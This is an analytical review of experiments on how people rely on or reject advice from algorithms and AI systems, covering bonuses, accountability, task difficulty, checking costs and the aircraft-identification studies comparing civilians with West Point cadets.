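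Final accuracy was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues treat these differences as statistically significant, but with groups of 60 people, differences this small could easily be chance. The targeted bonus did better on photographs where humans had the advantage, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, which is encouraging but also uncertain with groups of this size. People offered the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and finished fewer photographs.

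This experiment changed what people were paid for without raising the stakes, and they responded to that change. Rewarding correct answers gives people a reason to follow good advice and reject bad advice, but if they are rewarded for disagreeing or for appearing to work alone, they have a reason to reject advice whether it is good or bad.

### Having to justify a decision

Another way to make a decision matter to people is to make them accountable, so that they expect to explain or justify their performance to somebody else. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability in 2000. Students flew simulated flights like those in the researchers' earlier experiment, with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions.

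The students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for responding quickly, or for keeping the marker on its moving target, did not have the same benefit. This makes sense, because obeying a prompt is the fastest response, and checking a gauge takes attention away from the target. Managers who judge staff by the number of cases they clear may therefore encourage automation bias, even if they also tell staff to be careful.

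So accountability reduced acceptance of wrong advice. It was unlikely to make students reject correct advice too, because a student who checked a gauge would have seen that it agreed with a correct prompt. Accountability may work less well where the evidence is too ambiguous for checking to show whether the advice is right.

Professional pilots responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. A conference paper two years earlier, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, had also emphasised whether people felt accountable.

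The difference between being told you are accountable and feeling accountable matters to anyone who hopes to use accountability as a remedy. Pilots already answer for their passengers' lives and their own licences, so being told by an experimenter that they are accountable may add little. The link between feeling accountable and checking instruments is weaker evidence of a cause, because the researchers looked for it after the experiment had failed to produce the expected effect. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to do both.

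Accountability can also make people less willing to take good advice. Haduong and Smith cite a study by Gazit and co-authors (2023) in which the pressure of responsibility led managers to use AI less appropriately. However, the managers described what they would do rather than making real decisions.

### What a few cents can stand in for

The ten-cent stakes were small, but not compared with the participants' pay. In the film experiments, people could win or lose up to $0.60, and their basic payment was only £0.30. These amounts were large enough to change how often people asked for advice, but too small to justify much checking. A right answer was worth 20 cents more than a wrong one, which is one minute's pay at $12 an hour. A participant who valued their time at that rate had no financial reason to spend several minutes looking for a clip of the film.

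A surgeon or an investor has much more reason to spend time checking AI advice than a participant in an experiment does, so the experiments probably understate how much people would check when a mistake is serious and they have the means and time to check.

The cost of checking can't explain why people with AI so rarely said "I don't know", though, because declining took no time at all. Nor is it obvious that larger sums would have helped. Let *G* be the gain from a correct answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one. Someone who wants to maximise their average earnings should answer only if their chance of being right is greater than:

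*L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

The threshold is 50% whether the gain and loss are ten cents each or $1,000 each. People who were about 74% confident in the AI's answers would have thought it worth answering in both cases, unless the larger sum frightened them or prompted them to check.

The ratio between the loss and the gain matters more. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a right one earns, the confidence needed to justify answering rises to 91%, and a person who is 74% confident should decline. Many serious decisions carry a similar imbalance. The wrong drug may harm a patient far more than the right one would help, and the doctor can often order another test or ask a colleague first. None of these experiments tested a loss much larger than the gain, so they may underestimate how often people would hold back in such cases.

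Small sums also can't reproduce the fear of a serious mistake. Fear might make people check more, but it can also impair their performance, which psychologists call choking under pressure. Haduong and Smith saw no sign of choking in their first version, but $0.80 is too little to frighten most people.

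## Do people rely on algorithms more when the task is harder?

A harder task can leave people unable to check advice, even when higher stakes give them a reason to. People take more advice of every kind when they find a task hard, so researchers need to compare algorithmic advice with human advice to tell whether difficulty makes people rely more on algorithms in particular.

Bogert and colleagues compared reliance on algorithms and on other people in easy and hard tasks. They ran three experiments with about 1,500 online workers and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant estimated the number of people in ten photographs, five easy and five hard, showing crowds of 15 to 5,000. Each easy photograph was an enlarged corner of a hard one, so both kinds showed similar scenes. After each estimate, participants saw advice and could revise their answer. The advice was labeled as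 either the estimate of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true number.

In the first experiment, participants gave the crowd's advice about 0.13 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones, and the algorithm's advice about 0.17 more. The algorithm label made this increase 0.036 larger in the first experiment, 0.038 in the second and 0.037 in the third. Each result is only just statistically significant, but three nearly identical results are convincing together. Pooling them gives a plausible range of roughly 0.02 to 0.06 for the label's effect on the increase.

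People rely more on algorithms when the task is harder, but the increase is only slightly larger than it is for advice from a crowd. Suppose someone guesses that a picture shows 1,000 people and is then advised that it shows 2,000. If the picture is hard rather than easy, the person will move about 130 people further towards the advice when it comes from a crowd, and about 167 further when it comes from an algorithm. Most of the extra reliance on the algorithm is therefore a greater wish for help from any source.

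In the second experiment, each participant received advice from both an algorithm and an anonymous crowd. On the easy pictures, they did not give the algorithm's advice clearly more weight than the crowd's (a difference of 0.027, p = 0.18), so their preference for the algorithm came almost entirely from the hard pictures. These results don't show how people weigh an algorithm's advice against an expert's. Because the advice in these two experiments was perfect, moving an estimate towards it always made the estimate more accurate, so the extra reliance was not a sign of automation bias.

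### When the advice was wrong

In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than good advice. The difference was 0.11 when the advice was attributed to a crowd and more than 0.14 when it was attributed to an algorithm. Bogert and colleagues conclude that people penalize algorithms more than crowds for bad advice, which fits the older finding that people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err.

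But participants gave the algorithm more weight to begin with, so its weight had further to fall. Going by the paper's coefficients, even the doubled advice got slightly more weight when people thought it came from an algorithm. The abstract says that people more strongly disregarded inaccurate advice from an algorithm, which could easily give readers the opposite impression.

Difficulty affected the response to bad advice much more than the label did. Under the paper's variable coding, most or all of the gap between participants' responses to good and bad advice disappeared on the hard pictures. This makes sense because 40 is obviously wrong for a picture of 20 people, but 4,000 looks about as likely as 2,000 for a picture of 2,000. So participants took more advice on hard pictures and were also worse at telling good advice from bad. Bogert and colleagues say little about this result, although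 it has more bearing on over-reliance than their main finding.

### Two studies that disagree

Bogert and colleagues cite one study in which difficulty did not affect reliance on the algorithm and one in which greater difficulty reduced it. In the first, by Logg and colleagues, participants all estimated the weight of the same man, and their ratings of how hard this was did not predict how far they moved towards the advice. This is a weak test because everyone did the same task, so only perceived difficulty varied.

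The second study, *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020), analysed an eight-month tournament in which unpaid volunteers forecast political and economic events. For example, they predicted the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar for 29 June 2018. Some forecasters saw a statistical model's prediction and a control group did not. Nobody recorded an estimate before seeing the model, so the researchers used the control group's forecasts to infer what the others would have predicted without it. On average, forecasters gave the model a weight of only 0.14.

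The weight forecasters gave the model's advice fell by about 0.02 for each standard deviation increase in difficulty, though the result was not significant at the usual threshold in one of the two analyses that report it. Abeliuk and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that forecasters used the model's advice when the task was difficult, which is the opposite of what their results show.

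The study's measure of difficulty probably explains much of the conflict. It classed a question as difficult if the control group's forecasts turned out to be inaccurate, which nobody could know at the time. Forecasters have no particular reason to want help with a hard question that doesn't seem hard. Disagreement within the control group is a better guide to how uncertain a question seemed while it was open. People gave the model slightly more weight on questions where the control group disagreed more, but that effect was also too small to be sure of.

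The forecasters may also have been right to limit their reliance on the model. Events that people fail to predict are often hard to predict with a model built on past data too, whereas the crowd-counting advice was just as accurate on the hard pictures as on the easy ones. Abeliuk and colleagues accounted for the model's accuracy relative to the human forecasters', but they didn't compare the model with a human adviser. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish low trust in the model from high confidence in one's own forecast.

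### Using the algorithm only when it helps

In most experiments on advice, participants do best by following the algorithm every time. In experiments published in 2022, psychology students at the University of New South Wales faced a more realistic problem. They had to say whether a field of moving dots was drifting left or right. In the easy displays, 20% or 25% of the dots moved together, and in the hard ones, 1% or 2% did. An algorithm could show them an arrow with its answer, and they were told that it was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard displays.

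In training, without the algorithm, students got about 94% of the easy displays right and 53% of the hard ones, which is close to chance. Someone who never used the algorithm would therefore score about 74% overall, and someone who always followed it would score 70%. The best policy was to ignore it on the easy displays and follow it on the hard ones, which would give about 82%.

In one experiment, 162 students could request the algorithm's answer by pressing a key and waiting one second. They requested it on 8% of the easy displays. On the hard ones, students who had practised only on easy displays requested it 30% of the time, and those who had also practised on hard ones, 40%. The extra practice did not make them better at the task, but they had learned from it how badly they did. Overall, students scored 95% on the easy displays and 61% on the hard ones, an average of 78%, so they got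 about half the benefit the algorithm could have given them.

Another 65 students learned their own scores and the algorithm's after each block of displays. They asked for help on about half of the hard displays. The researchers had told one group that following the algorithm on every hard display was the best strategy, but this group didn't ask for help significantly more often than the other. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and others may have hoped to get better with practice.

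Students who saw the algorithm make mistakes early on did not avoid it afterwards, unlike participants in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. This may be because the students knew from the start that three answers in ten would be wrong, so the mistakes gave them no reason to trust it less.

When they asked for help on a hard display, students in every group agreed with the algorithm at least 83% of the time on average, whether it was right or wrong. On easy displays, they almost always agreed when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong. The crowd photographs showed the same pattern. By the definitions used here, over-reliance rose with difficulty, since students accepted most of the algorithm's wrong answers on hard displays. Accepting them was still reasonable, because the students had no better way of choosing.

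### When the machine finds the same items hard

This strategy worked because the researchers had fixed the algorithm's accuracy at 70% for every display. To decide whether to follow a machine, a person has to compare their own chance of being right on that item with the machine's. A person who finds an item hard learns that their own chance is low, but learns nothing about the machine's chance.

In an invented example, a person is right on 85% of easy items and 55% of hard ones, and half of the items are hard. Two machines are each right on 70% of items overall, but the second has trouble with the same items as the person.

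| Strategy | First machine: 70% on easy items, 70% on hard ones | Second machine: 90% on easy items, 50% on hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer alone | 70% | 70% |
| Always follow the machine | 70% | 70% |
| Follow it on hard items only | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| Follow it on easy items only | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The best strategy with the first machine is the worst with the second. A vendor could truthfully advertise either machine as "70% accurate", and the buyer could not tell from that figure which strategy to use.

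Decision aids that struggle with the same cases as people are probably more common than those that don't. A blurred scan or an ambiguous contract, for example, can be hard for both a person and a machine. In an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants chose which way to turn a ship to avoid a collision. The decision was hard when the two ships were on course to pass very close to each other, because it was difficult to see which side was safer. The researchers programmed the automated adviser to make more errors on these hard decisions because they thought real systems were likely to do the same.

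Machines also fail on items that people find easy. Ribeiro and co-authors (2016) discussed an image classifier that could confuse huskies with wolves because it relied on snow in the background. With a system like that, how hard a person finds a case doesn't indicate how likely the system is to get it right. Users need to know how accurate a system is on the cases they find hard, which a single overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

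### How self-confidence connects difficulty and reliance

People can't observe their own error rate while they work, so they go by how confident they feel. In the crowd-counting experiments, participants were about 0.6 points less confident on the hard pictures, on a four-point scale. The effect of difficulty on the weight they gave to advice fell from 0.13 to 0.08 when Bogert and colleagues controlled for confidence in the first estimate and other factors. Difficulty therefore probably affects reliance partly by lowering confidence, although the other controls may also have reduced the estimate.

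If difficulty increases reliance by lowering people's confidence, people will rely on an algorithm more when a task feels hard, whether or not it is. Many people get the bat-and-ball problem wrong because the wrong answer feels obvious, and people who think they already have the answer are unlikely to ask for help.

People with little skill may be especially prone to under-relying on AI because they tend to overrate themselves, a tendency called the Dunning–Kruger effect. The theory is that someone who lacks a skill also lacks the means to notice it. *Knowing About Knowing* tested whether such people under-rely on AI. Its 249 participants answered multiple-choice questions about the logic of short arguments, such as which fact would best support a physician's claim that people in one country suffer fewer ulcers. They answered alone, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final choice.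 The system answered four of every six questions correctly. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right.

| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |
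| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |

Participants who overrated themselves switched much less often and did much worse. The researchers conclude that an inflated view of one's own ability leads to under-reliance. This is plausible, but their measure partly guarantees the result, because it compares each person's estimate with their score after advice. Suppose two people both think they got four questions right. One accepted the AI's correct answers and got four, while the other rejected the same answers and got two. The researchers would class the first as accurate and the second as an overestimator, even though the second may have been no more confident than the first.

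The third row of the table adds to this doubt. The overestimators kept their right answers least often, even though people who are too attached to their own answers should be good at resisting wrong advice. The grouping seems to have separated people by how well they did at least as much as by how overconfident they were.

The researchers also gave some participants a four-question tutorial, with feedback and an explanation of each mistake. Participants who had misjudged their scores judged them better afterwards. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, a change that could be due to chance, but fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. The researchers suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group feel superior to the AI.

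A simpler explanation is luck. Someone who scores higher than expected on six questions was probably lucky, and will tend to do worse on the next six with or without a tutorial. Across all participants, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance on the second set of questions.

The forecasting tournament offers better evidence that skill matters, because Abeliuk and colleagues measured skill on 126 separate questions that had no machine forecasts. In their basic analysis, the more skilled half of forecasters gave the model a baseline weight of about 0.15, and the less skilled half about 0.07. The skilled forecasters also gave the model more weight when it was doing well compared with people, while the less skilled showed no clear sign of doing so. However, the researchers did not measure confidence, and the less skilled forecasters may have given the model less weight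 for some other reason, such as less interest in the tournament.

In the first crowd-counting experiment, people who received advice labelled as an algorithm's were more confident in their own first estimates, and spent slightly less time on them, than people who received advice labelled as a crowd's. This difference was absent on the first picture, before anyone had seen advice, so it must have developed during the experiment. If working with an algorithm makes people surer of themselves, they may become slower to notice that a task is too hard for them.

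### Hard to solve and hard to check

In the review mentioned earlier, Lyell and Coiera suggested that automation bias depends on how hard advice is to check, which can differ from how hard the task is to solve. They used the term "verification complexity" for the difficulty of checking advice, which can be estimated by counting the pieces of information a person has to process to do it. This difficulty seems to add up when people do several tasks at once, which could explain why researchers had mostly found automation bias during multitasking. Verification complexity could also explain why the bias appears in some single tasks that are laborious to check.

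Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tried to test the effect of complexity directly. They asked 120 medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients. Simple cases had three drugs to prescribe and six pieces of information in all, while complex ones had eight drugs and 17 pieces. Each case included one drug that would harm the patient. The software gave correct alerts in some cases, but in others it missed the harmful drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one. Students could look up any drug in a standard reference within the program, and were told always to do so.

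| | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the harmful drug, no alerts | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| Missed the harmful drug, correct alerts | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| Missed the harmful drug, incorrect alerts | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out the safe drug after a false alarm | 69.2% | 64.2% |

The software had a very large effect on errors in both directions, and complexity had almost none. Lyell and colleagues conclude that complexity did not affect automation bias. But the complex cases contained more information without being harder, since students without alerts did about equally well on both kinds of case (first row). So the experiment can't show what happens when difficulty rises.

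Checking a false alarm also took about as much work in complex cases as in simple ones, because a student who doubted an alert had to look up only one drug, whether the case had three drugs or eight. To catch a harmful drug that the software had missed, a student had to look up every drug in the case, which took longer in the complex cases. But students did not miss the harmful drug more often in those cases. Most already missed it in the simple cases, perhaps because they had stopped looking once they had the software to rely on.

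Records of what prescribers looked up support this explanation. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, found that fewer people opened the relevant reference pages when the software gave incorrect alerts than when it gave none, in both simple and complex cases. Those who spent less of their time on these pages made more errors of both kinds. The pages were a click away, so making it easy to check alerts does not guarantee that people will do so.

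When an answer is hard to find but quick to check, as with the prime factors of a large number, people can safely rely on a machine more as the problems get harder, as long as they check its answers.

The won-dollar forecast is hard both to make and to check, because few people can predict exchange rates and nobody knows the actual rate until the day arrives. A forecaster can look for mistakes in the data or the reasoning, but a sound method can still give a wrong answer. The only other evidence is the model's record on similar questions, and it takes many such questions to separate skill from luck.

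## What did the aircraft identification experiments show?

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. They varied the difficulty of an aircraft identification task and gave people advice from a machine in some rounds and from a person in others. Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with West Point cadets. The claim that people who know a little about AI defer to it most is based on the first experiment, and the claim that military training protects against automation bias is based on the second. Both claims depend heavily on how the researchers counted changed answers.

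### How the rounds worked

In both experiments, respondents classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice, and then kept or changed their answer. They first practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and immediate feedback, then did ten timed rounds with partly hidden aircraft.

The experiments randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether the screen described it as extensively tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right. The wording was otherwise identical. In about one in nine rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

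The advice was right only about half the time, regardless of how the screen described the adviser. An algorithm described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than one described as still in training, but respondents could not have known this. The task was also hard for the public. According to Horowitz and Kahn, people got an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53%, when guessing would have given 50%.

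### Algorithm or human analyst

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's first regression, AI advice raises switching by 4.5 percentage points, but this is no evidence that people preferred the algorithm. The regression covers 90,160 rounds, including about 10,000 without advice, in which nobody could switch. If people switched in exactly 23% of rounds with either adviser, grouping the rounds without advice with the human-advice rounds would lower that group's rate to about 18.4% and create a gap of 4.6 points.

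People showed no consistent preference in the simple averages either. When the adviser was described as fully tested, they switched most often for the human analyst. When it was described as still in training, they switched more often for the algorithm, perhaps because they thought it was safer than a person at that stage. Describing the adviser as extensively tested had little effect overall, raising switching by 1.7 points for the algorithm and 1.6 points for the human.

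### The curve by AI background

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as a person's AI background increased. They scored that background from 0 to 1, giving 40% of the weight to familiarity with AI, such as having read about it in the news, 40% to experience of programming and using AI applications, and 20% to knowledge. The knowledge questions were so hard that only 25 of 9,016 people got both completely right.

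The table gives the predicted share of people who changed their answer after AI advice.

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background overall | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The researchers see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little think they understand it and rely on it too much, and those who know a lot also know its limits. They draw on *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018), in which people learned tasks such as diagnosing invented diseases. Beginners were not overconfident at first but became so after a few learning experiences.

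The rise in the curve has better support than the fall. With *B* as the background score, the part of the regression that produces the curve is:

change in log-odds of switching = 1.289 × *B* − 1.547 × *B*²

The fitted curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, but three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so for most of the sample the curve only rises. The 16% figure is the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary table, the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as the 20% for people with no background. The simple averages do fall after the middle scores, so the decline may be real, but it is smaller than the headline figures make it look.

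The psychological explanation is also uncertain. The Dunning–Kruger effect concerns people's opinion of their own ability, and someone who overrates their skill at spotting aircraft should switch less, not more. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that people who misjudge themselves when using AI are not always overconfident. Horowitz and Kahn's version concerns people who overestimate their understanding of AI. To test it, they would have had to compare how much people thought they knew about AI with how much they actually knew.

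Other research conflicts with the low end of the curve. Using cross-country data and six further studies, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* that people who know less about AI are typically more receptive to it, because they are more likely to see it as magical. Both results could be right, since being open to AI products is different from changing an answer about an aircraft. But together they don't support a general rule that ignorance makes people averse to algorithms.

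### What switching leaves out

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they relied too much on AI. A change could correct a mistake or create one, and the paper counts people as having switched even if they abandoned an answer that the AI had just confirmed. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies from their review that measured only switching or agreement.

The percentages also make people look more resistant to advice than they were. If advice is randomly right half the time, it will contradict the first answer in half of all rounds, however skilled the person is. If people switched answers only when the AI disagreed with them, switching in 25% of all rounds with AI advice means switching in 50% of the disagreements.

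An appendix to the paper comes closer to measuring good judgment. It reports how often switching to the AI's answer corrected a mistake, among people who had done badly during practice. This share rose from about 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. This is better evidence than the curve that knowing about AI helps, but it leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it doesn't measure how much good advice people refused.

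### Harder pictures

In the five harder rounds, people switched more often, by 3.5 percentage points for AI advice and 4.1 points for human advice. The difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. People wanted more help from any source, much as in the crowd-counting experiments.

Even this modest effect is hard to attribute to difficulty, because the harder rounds always came last. By then people had seen several pieces of advice, and some were probably tired or bored. Randomizing the order of the rounds would have separated these influences. People also had no way to verify the advice for some of the harder pictures.

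The contrast in difficulty may also have been small for many respondents. People who score 53% on clear pictures with unlimited time can't do much worse when the task gets harder. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a task people can do becomes one they can't.

Practice scores give some evidence that confidence matters. People who had got every practice picture wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those who had got them all right. When the advice came from a fully tested human analyst, however, people switched about 24% of the time whatever their practice score. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since people had seen how they did, but it also measures skill, and people who could identify the planes had better reasons to keep their answers.

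### Cadets and the public

The second experiment cast doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's defense of using the general public, which was that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Kahn and colleagues emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these respondents with the 702 people in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

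| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Average AI background score | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion, as a share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

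The cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow wrong advice from the AI, a difference too large to be due to chance. This contradicts the worry that officers who have learned to act fast will defer to machines more than civilians do.

The cadets switched much less often than the public, although the fitted curve would predict that they switch slightly more often. Kahn and colleagues write that the cadets started further along the curve, towards accurate calibration, but the cadets' average score of 0.41 is almost exactly where the curve peaks. The new study gave knowledge more weight in the score, but applying the original weights to the published averages still puts the cadets at about 0.39.

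### Did both groups reject good advice equally often?

The figures for algorithm aversion are probably nearly identical because of how the researchers counted it. The cadets' totals, examined earlier, suggest that the count includes people who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed, and so do the public's totals.

Kahn and colleagues describe keeping only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they appear to have also included people who already agreed with the AI. The public completed 7,020 rounds. Half were easier rounds, and AI advice came in about 45% of rounds, so about 1,580 easier rounds had AI advice (7,020 × 0.45 ÷ 2). The AI should have contradicted the first answer in about half of these, or 790, but the analysis covers 1,592.

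If half of the 1,592 trials had correct advice, the 718 counted as aversion would be 90% of those 796 trials. Assuming that half of each group's trials had wrong advice gives rates close to the adjusted figures. The public followed wrong advice in 143 of 796 trials (18.0%, compared with an adjusted 18.2%), and the cadets did so in 20 of 258 (7.8%, compared with 8.3%).

Practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often people actually rejected correct advice. The calculation below assumes that each group's first answers were as accurate as its practice answers, and that people never changed a correct answer after the AI confirmed it.

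| Easier rounds with right AI advice (estimates) | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All such rounds | 796 | 258 |
| Counted as aversion in the paper | 718 | 229 |
| First answer already right | 414 | 199 |
| First answer wrong | 382 | 59 |
| First answer wrong, and kept | 304 | 30 |
| Share of wrong first answers kept | 80% | 51% |

On these estimates, the cadets were much less likely than the public to reject good advice. The paper's measure doesn't show this because the cadets' first answers were right more often, so more of what it counts as their "aversion" was agreement with the advice.

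The exact numbers are unreliable. If they were correct, members of the public gave up a right first answer for wrong advice 35% of the time (143 of 414), but gave up a wrong first answer for right advice only 20% of the time. That would be strange, so the public had probably become more accurate after practising. If their first answers were right 65% of the time, they rejected about 72% of the good advice that contradicted those answers. The time limit may also have made the cadets less accurate than in practice. If they too were right 65% of the time, they rejected about 68% of such advice. The gap between the two groups' rejection rates could therefore be large or small.

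This means the published percentages can't establish one of the paper's main conclusions, that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues draw this conclusion because the cadets showed less automation bias but no less algorithm aversion. It may still be true, and the researchers could settle the question by reporting how often each group switched answers when the AI contradicted them, separately for right and wrong advice.

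### Was it the training?

West Point cadets learn about AI whatever they study, and the academy's theme for the 2024–25 academic year was humans and machines on the battlefield. Michael Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the result suggests training could reduce automation bias in the military, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today. The article's headline overstates the evidence, because nobody randomly assigned the training or tested the cadets before and after it.

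Skill at the task is a simpler explanation. Someone who can identify the aircraft has good reason to ignore a wrong recommendation, whatever they know about AI. Cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60% lower than the public's after the regression controlled for practice scores. But those scores were based on only five pictures, and someone guessing would get at least four right almost one time in five. Controlling for such a noisy score removes only part of any difference in skill.

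The cadets were also about as reluctant to switch for a human analyst as for the AI. According to the paper's text, they switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% of rounds with human advice, compared with 12.1% and 11.1% for the public. (The rates in the paper's tables are about twice as high, and the paper doesn't explain why, but the cadets switched much less often than the public in both the text and the tables.) Greater skill would make people more resistant to advice from either source, and so might general military training, which teaches cadets to make decisions and stand by them. Lessons about the limits of AI would not obviously make people more resistant to human advice.

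Measures of AI background and attitudes towards AI also didn't predict who followed wrong advice. The analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship, so a curved one is still possible. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, by contrast, attitudes towards AI were the strongest predictor of performance, and sceptics caught more of the AI's errors. The cadets were more sceptical than the public that AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed (a net figure of −6.9 points), while the public leaned clearly towards agreeing (+26.6).

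The cadets' response to the description of the adviser is the best sign that training had some effect. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. West Point tries to teach cadets to consider how well a system has been tested, which is a sensible habit. But both kinds of adviser were equally accurate in this experiment, so the habit didn't help, and the study can't show whether it leads to better decisions.

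The two groups differed in other ways too. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public sample. Of the cadets, 59% studied science or engineering, compared with 36% of the public. The cadets all attended one selective American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

The surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the aircraft task has not changed and the average person still knows little about AI. The first reason is sound for people's ability to do the task. The second is weaker, because people's willingness to take a machine's advice could have changed between 2022 and 2025 even if their knowledge had not. The researchers also accept that greater exposure to AI tools explains some of the cadets' higher scores. A better test would randomly assign cadets to take an AI course before or after the experiment.

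Neither aircraft identification experiment varied the stakes, and participants faced no real consequences for misidentifying a plane, so the results may not carry over to more realistic conditions. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes two other experiments, in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made decisions with a replica of a real AI targeting system. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

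## How do stakes and difficulty work together?

High-stakes decisions are often difficult too. How stakes and difficulty combine depends on whether a person is deciding to adopt an aid, by consulting it or letting it decide, or deciding whether to test its advice after seeing it. Studies often merge these two decisions.

People can be wary about adopting an aid and still use it carelessly. The students who picked a program or a consultant for an imaginary company never saw the program's advice, so they decided only whether to adopt it. In the flight simulator, the aid was always on, and students only had to decide whether to check it. In an experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for cancer could choose whether to see a computer's markings, and they chose to see them on 34% of trials. On those trials, they missed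 about as many cancers as when the markings appeared automatically. The comparison included only 17 people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Whether to use the aid at all

Holstein and colleagues, who tested bonuses for independent work, also derived a rule for when a self-interested person should accept an AI's answer without attempting the task. A correct decision brings a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and working alone takes effort. Accepting pays when:

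AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose that solving a problem alone takes $2 worth of effort. If the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one add up to $10, accepting an AI's answer is worthwhile as long as the AI is no more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the person. If they add up to $100, the limit drops to 2 points.

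Higher stakes therefore make saving effort a weaker reason to adopt an aid, but no reason to refuse a more accurate one. A harder task takes more effort and lowers the person's own chance of being right, and both make the aid more attractive. This fits evidence, cited in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), that people will wait longer for AI advice on harder tasks. When people prefer a human expert for a serious decision, the reason must be something the rule leaves out, such as doubt about the stated success rates or fear of blame.

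People may rely on an aid more as a task gets harder, but still too little. *Leaving money on the table* had 127 people do a detection task with and without a diagnostic aid, and varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid. Performance with the aid fell furthest short of the best possible when the task was hardest and when the aid was most reliable.

### When is checking worthwhile?

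Under the earlier rule, advice on the screen is worth checking when *p* × *d* × *L* (the chance that the advice is wrong, the chance that a check reveals this, and the loss from an error) exceeds the effort of checking, *c*. The rule is an illustration, since few people do this arithmetic. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a similar assumption in engineers' models of how operators monitor equipment, which is that people attend to information according to its expected value and the effort of getting it.

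A check is worth making when the possible loss exceeds *c* ÷ (*p* × *d*), where *c* is the cost of the check, *p* is the believed chance that the aid is wrong, and *d* is the share of errors the check reveals. Suppose someone believes that an aid is wrong one time in ten. A $2 check that reveals 80% of errors is worth making when more than $25 is at stake, while a $5 check that reveals only 30% is worth making above about $167. The table shows what each check is worth when the loss is $10 or $100.

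| | Easy check (costs $2, reveals 80% of errors) | Costly check (costs $5, reveals 30% of errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes ($10) | Worth $0.80, so don't check | Worth $0.30, so don't check |
| High stakes ($100) | Worth $8, so check | Worth $3, so don't check |

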